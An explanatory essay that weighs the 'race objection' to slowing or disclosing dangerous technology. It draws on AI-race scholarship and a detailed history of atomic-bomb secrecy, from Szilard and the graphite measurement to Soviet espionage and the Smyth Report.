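# Secret development of dangerous technology when a rival may get there first

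## What is the race objection to delay and disclosure?

The race objection is that delaying a dangerous technology, or being open about it, is a mistake because a rival will then reach it first. Scientists and officials raised it during the Second World War, when they feared a German atomic bomb, and again in 1949 and 1950, when the United States was deciding whether to rush the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. It is now a standard reply to people who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes US President Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from September 2026.

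The party facing the choice is usually a government, but sometimes a company or laboratory. It could build something that might do great harm, and it suspects that a competitor could build the same thing. The race objection is sometimes a good reason to continue development. Whether it is in a particular case depends on a few claims about the rival and the technology, and evidence can bear on each of them.

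### Whether, how fast, and what to reveal

The developer has to decide whether to build the technology, how fast to build it, and what to tell other people. People arguing about rivals tend to treat these as one decision, but a government can make each one separately. It can build slowly, build at full speed and announce that it is doing so, or decide against a weapon and still keep the underlying research secret.

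In *Selective Disclosure*, the US defence strategist Mahnken (2020) treats the choice of what to reveal as a strategic decision. He describes military programmes that are public from the start, classified programmes that hide a capability or its key features, and deliberate revelations meant to provoke a rival into a response, such as spending money on countermeasures. Governments sometimes make this decision without noticing, because officials follow classification guidelines and procurement routines.

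A developer that does choose secrecy can hide three different things:

- Secrecy of existence means hiding that there is a project. The American public learned of the wartime bomb project only after the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.
- Secrecy of progress means hiding how far a known project has got. In the late 1950s the world knew that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles, but not how few it had.
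- Secrecy of method means hiding how to make the thing. US research on stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, began in the open, and the government classified it later.

Hiding a project's existence leaves outsiders with fewer ways to respond than the other two do. The legal scholar Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret "deep" when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and "shallow" when the public understands that officials are withholding particular information. These are the ends of a continuum, and a secret's place on it depends on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. People can protest against a shallow secret, ask for an inspection or bargain over it, but they can't do any of this if they don't know the project exists.

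The race objection may justify one kind of secrecy without justifying others. Keeping a method secret makes it harder for a rival to copy. Keeping progress secret is harder to assess, because a rival that cannot see how far a project has got may assume the worst and hurry, or may underestimate it. Mahnken worries about underestimation, because a competitor that discounts real but classified American capabilities could become confident enough to use force.

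### The premises behind the objection

Stated in full, the objection needs four premises:

1. The rival is trying to build the technology, and is able to.
2. The rival's being first would be much worse than the developer's being first.
3. Delay or disclosure raises the rival's chance of being first by more than it lowers the danger, once both are weighted by the harm at stake.
4. No enforceable agreement is available that would hold both sides back.

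Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing in AI in a similar way before arguing against it. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On their account, people who favour racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would give an actor the power to dominate everyone else, that national security and prosperity depend on who gets that power, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. These assumptions concern the rival's effort and the harm of its victory, but not the downsides of waiting or the chance of an agreement, so a developer could accept them all and still do better to wait.

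Ordinary intelligence work can investigate whether the rival is trying to build the technology and is able to. The useful signs are budgets, purchases of scarce materials or computer chips, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for such signs in AI in 2025 and concluded that there was no race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models for anyone to download. Such evidence is weaker against a rival that hides its work well, and it can go out of date.

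How bad it would be for the rival to be first depends on what the rival would do with the technology and how vulnerable everyone else would be. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Its advocates thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed on every fact about Soviet progress and still disagreed about the danger. Relevant evidence would include the strength of the loser's existing forces and the time it would need to copy the winner. The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI developer might dominate a competitor far behind it but gain no such power over one only slightly behind,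 particularly if the competitor can steal its systems.

The risk of delay depends on the front-runner's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its present capability. A six-month pause does little harm to a three-year lead but may erase a three-month one. The safety benefit of a pause is harder to estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is substantial, because if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems and should make less progress on safety by the time any given level of capability arrives. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so slowing the development of those systems slows safety research too. To judge between these arguments, one would want to know what has limited safety work in the past and whether more time would have removed that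 limit.

The strength of the race objection to disclosure depends on how much the revealed information would help the rival. A published method might save the rival years, while an admission that the project exists would give it no technical help, though it might give it a motive. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off that states face with secret military capabilities, between signalling them for political advantage and concealing them to keep them effective in war. They find that states reveal a capability more readily when they might be able to replace it with a similar one, and when it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it. Applying the race objection equally to all disclosure would ignore distinctions that governments already make.

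For agreements, the relevant evidence is whether each side could detect cheating in time to respond, and whether the cheater would then lose more than it gained. Jervis concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later, but it can relieve immediate worries and give warning. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones also helps, because each side then loses little from a single betrayal.

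Sometimes people don't consider that both sides could hold back. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases: Britain builds while Russia stays inactive, Russia builds while Britain stays inactive, and both build. The author did not mention a fourth case, in which neither builds. Judging from the three cases, the author thought building was wiser and recommended it.

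### A simple test

The premises about harm and delay can be turned into a rough calculation of expected harm, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is. If no agreement is available, racing is better than waiting only if

(rise in the rival's chance of being first if the developer waits) × (harm of the rival being first)

is greater than

(fall in accident risk if the developer waits) × (harm of an accident).

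The numbers in the next two examples are invented. An accident counts as a harm of 1 and a rival's victory as a harm of 0.5.

| | Determined rival | Rival barely trying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's chance of being first if the developer races | 20% | 2% |
| Rival's chance of being first if the developer waits | 40% | 5% |
| Accident risk if the developer races | 15% | 15% |
| Accident risk if the developer waits | 8% | 8% |
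| Harm that waiting adds | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 |
| Harm that waiting avoids | 0.07 × 1 = 0.07 | 0.07 × 1 = 0.07 |
| Better choice | Race | Wait |

The danger of the technology and the harm from losing the race are the same in both columns. Only the rival's effort differs. With these harms, racing is the better choice if waiting would raise the rival's chance of being first by more than 14 percentage points.

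The verdict for racing a determined rival is less secure than the verdict for waiting when the rival is barely trying. Against the determined rival, waiting would be better if a rival's victory were a harm of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and reasonable people could differ by that much. Against the rival that is barely trying, racing would make sense only if the developer thought a rival's victory was more than twice as bad as an accident.

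If an accident would harm everyone, the risk has to include accidents that the rival might cause. Waiting makes a developer's own work safer, but it also makes it more likely that somebody less careful finishes first, so the fall in accident risk from 15% to 8% may be too optimistic. Disclosure involves the same trade-off.

### When the rival reacts

The largest omission is the rival's response to the developer's choice. The rival's effort is fixed in each column, but real rivals watch each other, and the theory of the security dilemma gives a reason to expect them to react.

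In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, British leaders saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right but overlooked how Germany saw the British fleet.

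The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. A government that believes its own arms are obviously defensive will conclude that anyone who objects must have aggressive plans. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that thought the new NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. But too much sympathy for a rival's fears is also dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis says their policy "helped destroy Europe".

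The rival's reaction can change the result of the test in either direction. Suppose a sprint by the developer would frighten the barely trying rival into sprinting too. The rival's chance of being first might then be 10% if the developer races and 5% if the developer waits (these numbers are again invented). Waiting would lower both the rival's chance and the accident risk, so the test would give no reason to race. But suppose the rival would treat a pause as an opportunity, and its chance would rise from 2% if the developer races to 20% if the developer waits. Waiting would then add a harm of 0.09 and avoid 0.07, so racing would be better by this test.

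Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the first kind of reaction is the one to worry about in AI. A state that races may convince its opponent that restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it feared. A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave the same way, a state that extends its lead gives its rival a reason to develop AI less safely. That is far from certain, because the game had none of the intelligence agencies, budgets or elections that shape a real programme.

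A formal model supports the objection somewhat more. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance) or pause. A catastrophe harms both states. If the winner has raced, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

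When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If its rival races, the threshold rises to about 8.9 times. Between those figures, neither state has a reason to change course alone, whether both are pausing or both are racing. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

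The model also includes cases in which the leading state does best to pause while the trailing state does best to race. People who raise the race objection have this outcome in mind. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that each state in their model chooses only once, so neither can watch the other and adjust.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how firmly the rival is committed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They think no state can ever know that for certain. Evidence that a rival is working on the technology counts against waiting only if there is also some reason to think the rival would keep working just as hard if the developer slowed down.

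## Did secrecy decide who got the atomic bomb first?

The strongest case for the race objection comes from the Second World War. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They tried to keep their discoveries from German scientists and urged the British and American governments to start work on one. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, and Germany never came close to having one.

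Secrecy probably had little to do with who got the bomb first. The German army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany lacked enough materials and spare industrial capacity to build one. Secrecy may have slowed German research a little. American security officers also used it to stop a physicist from telling colleagues that he was leaving because the German threat had gone.

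### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after he escaped from Germany to England. If a neutron could make an atomic nucleus give off two neutrons, those two could set off two more nuclei, and so on. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, but he saw that such a reaction might make a bomb possible. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on letters and interviews, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction would not work, and some suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent.

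In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and that being cautious meant playing it down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

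A chain reaction needs fission to release enough new neutrons. Groups at Columbia and under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris were both trying to count them. In March 1939 Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, but the French had just published that fission releases some neutrons. Szilard argued that the number was still worth keeping secret. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

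Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as he knew, its only backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. A news service had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced his result. His reasoning was close to the race objection, except that the race was to publish. Restraint seemed pointless because someone else would go ahead.

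On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks Szilard had come "within an inch of success" in seeking an agreement on secrecy, but such an agreement might have gained only a few months. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once fission was known, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. The French paper also alarmed Britain, whose research later did much to get the American project moving.

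Szilard's idea worked better in 1940. The American government declined to censor physicists and suggested that they censor themselves. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Authors would get credit later, with the original date of their work. Within weeks the committee was vetting American fission research, although the United States was still neutral. Joliot-Curie had worried that somebody would publish anyway, but Breit largely avoided that problem by going to the editors, who could hold back nearly everyone in the country. The fall of France also made physicists more willing to agree.

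One of the papers they withheld was by Louis Turner at Princeton. Turner had worked out that a nuclear reactor, which runs a chain reaction at a controlled rate, would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, the fuel of the Nagasaki bomb. In May 1940, Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper. According to Ord, German scientists had the same idea by July, so the delay gained almost nothing against Germany. It may have mattered more against the Soviet Union, which learned of the plutonium route through espionage in 1943.

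### The graphite measurement

The case of graphite is a better argument for secrecy. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water was very scarce and came mainly from a single plant in Norway.

In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a graphite reactor might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Germany and found much higher absorption. The Germans gave up on graphite, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart suggests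 that publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns (mb), and a lower number is better for a moderator. Bothe's graphite, from Siemens, measured 9.2 mb. He burned some of it and tested the ash to see how much absorption came from impurities. The ash accounted for about 1.7 mb, and he attributed the other 7.5 mb to the carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8 mb, so carbon looked unpromising.

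Bothe had missed the boron in his graphite. A few parts per million are enough to spoil graphite, and much of the boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns. Fermi ran the same kind of ash test in the same month and also found less than half the absorption he expected. He knew something was wrong because an American manufacturer had already measured the boron by another method. Szilard guessed that the boron had evaporated. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the Siemens graphite a few months after Bothe's experiment.

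Park and colleagues' corrected figures show how far apart the two countries' materials were:

| Material | Absorption (mb) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American commercial graphite (AGS/AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Graphite from the Speer company | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
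| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

The German army knew about the boron before it ruled out graphite. Its February 1942 review mentioned the impurities but concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Heating graphite did not remove boron. The Americans avoided this problem by finding an unusually clean petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, at an oil company in Pennsylvania. They then gave the work the highest priority in the war economy, and Fermi had a working reactor in December 1942. Germany had imported its petroleum coke from the United States until January 1940, and by 1941 its steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

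The story that Bothe's error had misled everyone came largely from Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, after the war. The historian Mark Walker had questioned Heisenberg's account long before Park and colleagues did their calculations. Their work makes it harder still to believe that keeping Fermi's figure secret saved the Allies. German scientists would have learned from the figure that pure carbon absorbs few neutrons, which Heisenberg had predicted in 1939. They would also have had reason to suspect that Bothe's sample was impure, which Hanle reported in 1941, but they would still have needed a source of clean coke.

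Still, if the Germans had read Fermi's figure in mid-1940, they might have started looking for better material before their shortages became so severe. But the government expected a short war and had little reason to pay for the search. Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite's qualities in an American journal in 1940, and German scientists apparently did not notice. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Katja Grace's research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasonably concludes that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

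### Why Germany gave up on a wartime bomb

The German army had managed uranium research since September 1939. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 2024) explains that the work had low priority while Germany was winning quickly, because new weapons seemed unnecessary for a short war. In December 1941 the advance on Moscow collapsed and the United States entered the war. The army now faced a long fight with scarce resources, and it wanted to keep only research that would soon be useful.

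The February 1942 review concluded that uranium would not decide the war, and the army handed the project to the civilian education ministry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled physicists telling him that a bomb would take three or four years. Research continued on a modest scale, partly because the Germans thought the Americans were working on the same problem. The worry that a rival might get there first therefore influenced Germany too, but not enough to produce a crash programme.

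After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima arrived, they argued about why they had failed. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Erich Bagge, another of the ten, privately called this absurd and said it was not true of all of them. Walker regards Weizsäcker's version as part of a legend that the scientists built together, so it is poor evidence that Germany held back on purpose.

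Hiding the existence of the American project may have been more valuable than hiding the carbon figure. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was feasible to be one of the most important secrets, because a government that doesn't know this risks spending a fortune on nothing. In 1942 the Germans thought it very unlikely that anyone would build a bomb during the war. Proof that the Americans were building huge factories might have changed their minds.

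It is unclear how well the secret held. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it did, since officials might have received reports and not believed them. A story Heisenberg told at Farm Hall, recounted in *Heisenberg’s Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013), fits that suggestion. Heisenberg said that about a year earlier he had heard of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and had been asked whether it was possible. He still reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief at first.

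A German government that knew everything might have tried harder and still failed, because better information would not have removed its other problems. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Allied aircraft were bombing German industry. Weizsäcker thought the Americans would have destroyed any German bomb factories.

### What the Allies believed

The Allies' fear of a German bomb peaked just as Germany was losing interest in building one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) shows that Compton had no intelligence to support this date. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier. The warning also supported his request for a faster American programme,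 although Wellerstein thinks his fear was genuine.

Compton was right about what German scientists understood, but he did not know what their government had decided to do. The memo also called for more intelligence work, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), did not set up a dedicated intelligence group until late 1943. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies spied so little on the rival they were racing.

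The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. According to a 1986 book, Rosbaud reported the German decision to give up in 1942, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the evidence for this thin. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow, and there was no sign of industry on the scale a bomb would need.

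Groves did not accept this as final. In early 1944 he wrote that the Allies first had to explain away reports that Germany had uranium and that its scientists had shown an early interest. By that standard, almost nothing short of occupying Germany could have settled the matter. Groves should have given more weight to the lack of factories, since he knew from his own project how large and visible such an effort had to be. But he was weighing the money still to be spent, more than half of the project's total cost, against a small chance of an enormous disaster.

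Other officials became less worried. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy", but in June he described the race in the past tense. In November, a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos examined German papers and laboratories as Allied troops advanced. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to get one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment.

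The American project continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the main bomb laboratory, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked to leave when it became clear that Germany had given up, and he was the only scientist to do so on those grounds.

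Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

An intelligence officer told Rotblat not to discuss his real reason for leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. This secrecy kept his doubts from others who had joined for the same reason, but it could not have kept anything useful from Germany. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had already told the atomic scientists to leave policy alone. If more of them had debated the German evidence in late 1944, they might have reconsidered, though many would probably have stayed anyway, judging by the reasons they gave Rotblat.

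### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The fear of Germany also affected how scientists handled a much larger danger. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction might spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, and the physicist Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think that the reaction would die out. Compton said years later that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. On that view, no German victory could be as bad as such an accident, so in a simple comparison of expected harm, even a tiny chance of the accident would outweigh the danger of Germany getting the bomb first. Compton remembered being willing to go ahead only if the chance was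 below about three in a million, although nobody could reliably calculate a probability that small.

The scientists investigated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. But a small group inside a secret project made that judgement for everyone on Earth, and no outside physicist could check it. The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. It found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, but still recommended more work. Some unease lasted until the first test, when Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

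By then Germany had surrendered, so the race with Germany was no longer a reason to hurry. The project still had other deadlines, including the war with Japan and President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. An independent review would have taken some time, but the project's leaders could no longer say that the delay might let Hitler get the bomb first.

### Did the project bring the bomb forward by a decade?

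Some critics argue that the scientists' fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. They say the United States would not have made such an effort without the scientists' advocacy, and Congress would not have paid for it in peacetime. Ord puts the cost at 0.4% of American national income in 1944, the peak year. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

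Part of this is convincing. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much without credible reports of a German project, and concludes that without them there would have been no bomb in the summer of 1945. There would then have been no atomic bombing of Hiroshima to show other governments that such a weapon worked.

The role of the American advocates is less clear. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prompted by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. In 1947 Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But the letter led only to a small committee with little money, and according to MIRI's summary of Grace's research, the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the work.

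British research had more to do with who got the bomb first than secrecy did. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that undergoes fission most easily. An earlier French estimate, for a different design, was several tons. Frisch and Peierls's figure was too low, but it made a bomb look practical. A British committee known as MAUD confirmed in July 1941 that one could be built and sent its report to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and they pressed for a full programme. American spending in the three years after September 1942 was more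 than a hundred times what it had been in the previous three.

If Szilard and Einstein had kept quiet, the British might well have prompted the Americans to start work on a bomb anyway. But Frisch and Peierls also feared a German bomb, so this does not show that the bomb would have been ready in 1945 without the fear of Hitler.

The figure of a decade is a guess. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, even though it knew that the weapon worked and had stolen American designs. A country that started in earnest in 1945 with neither advantage would probably have needed at least five years, which makes the early 1950s plausible. A longer delay would have required governments to ignore the possibility of a bomb after the war, which seems unlikely because many physicists already knew about it and the United States and the Soviet Union would soon have had reason to fear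 each other. The MAUD report had also estimated the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually spent. A peacetime government might have started because of that estimate and learned the real cost only later.

It would also be unfair to judge the decision to start the bomb project by what historians know now. Between 1939 and 1942 the Allies knew that German chemists had discovered fission, that Germany had excellent physicists, and that it had captured the heavy-water plant in Norway. They had no way to reach an agreement with Hitler that would restrain both sides. Even a modest chance that only Germany would have atomic bombs was a strong reason to build them, and an American pause would not have reduced that danger.

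The decision to keep going at full speed is harder to defend. British intelligence had reached its conclusion about Germany by the end of 1943, and by Ord's figures about half of the project's total spending came in 1944. Slowing down then would have carried some risk, since the British could have been wrong. By the end of 1944 that risk was very small, and the case for continuing rested on Japan, the Soviet Union, and the money already spent.

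## Would openness with the Soviet Union have prevented the arms race?

American officials hid the Manhattan Project from the Soviet Union, an ally, as well as from Germany. Some scientists, and eventually the secretary of war, thought this was dangerous. They argued that if the United States revealed the bomb by surprise, Stalin would have little reason to trust an American offer to control it, and the two countries would race to build more.

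Openness probably would not have prevented the arms race. Stalin already knew about the American project and wanted a bomb of his own. Approaching the Soviets early might have made relations somewhat less bitter.

### The missing physics papers

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign science journals. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it. American physicists had published no response, and papers on nuclear physics had vanished from the journals. According to Scientific Russia, Flerov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

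The papers had vanished because Gregory Breit organised voluntary censorship in 1940. *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, kept its withheld papers unpublished until 1946, according to APS News (2024). Others besides Flerov noticed their absence. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, later a senior figure in the Soviet project, as saying that American silence about spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

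Breit's committee kept the results secret, but anyone who knew the field could see that fission papers were missing from the journals. TIME reported the censorship and pointed out that *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. The journals might have disguised the gap by printing fission papers that were no use for a bomb, but in 1940 nobody could be sure which ones those were.

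Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet project. By October 1941 Soviet intelligence already had the MAUD report, the British study that found a bomb was practical. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* says nothing came of the report at first because German troops were driving towards Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work on a bomb.

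### What the spies delivered

The Soviets got the MAUD report from John Cairncross, one of a group of British spies who had studied at Cambridge. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge of the Soviet project, read it late in 1942 and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Soviet physicists had already made some progress on their own. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published after wondering whether he should.

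For a couple of years Britain was also Moscow's main source on the American work, according to an interview in Voices of the Manhattan Project. The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. Fuchs reported that reactor-made plutonium has a high rate of spontaneous fission, which would make a simple bomb go off too early and fizzle. The Soviets had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered this themselves at the time.

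Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov and Khariton based the first Soviet bomb on it (Holloway, Cold War International History Project, 1994). Historians identified one of the other spies, Seborer, only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

Soviet leaders did surprisingly little with all this during the war. In 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that the state of Soviet uranium work was still "completely unsatisfactory". In May 1945 they asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The crash programme began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

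The Soviet Union knew for nearly four years that other countries were working on a bomb but did not race them. It started racing once the United States had shown that the bomb worked and had used it on a city. The end of the war also freed people and money, so Hiroshima may not explain the whole change.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway thinks espionage saved it "months or even years" (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians put the saving at one to two years. Kurchatov wrote at the time that the stolen information let his team skip many laborious stages of the work.

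It is hard to say more exactly how much time the stolen design saved, because the Soviets were also short of materials. In August 1945 they did not know where they would get enough uranium. Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later, technical problems shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Without Fuchs's description, his team could have done some of its own design work while it waited for plutonium, so the stolen design may have saved less time than the design work would have taken.

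### The Smyth Report

The United States also released some information itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set a clear limit on what scientists could discuss in public. He thought the account would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control nuclear weapons.

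From Smyth's report, readers could learn how large the effort had been and which methods had worked, though not how to build a bomb. They could also guess from his omissions which methods had failed. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, where a by-product of fission absorbed neutrons and stopped the chain reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the cut, much as Flerov had noticed the missing papers.

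Zaidi and Dafoe say the translation helped the Soviet project in early 1946, when it was struggling to build its first reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. This help was real, but probably small compared with what Fuchs had supplied. The report also finally let Americans outside the project discuss the bomb with some idea of what it was. Even Szilard and other opponents of secrecy attacked the report for helping the Soviets, because they wanted to discredit the army's management of atomic energy.

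### The case for telling Moscow early

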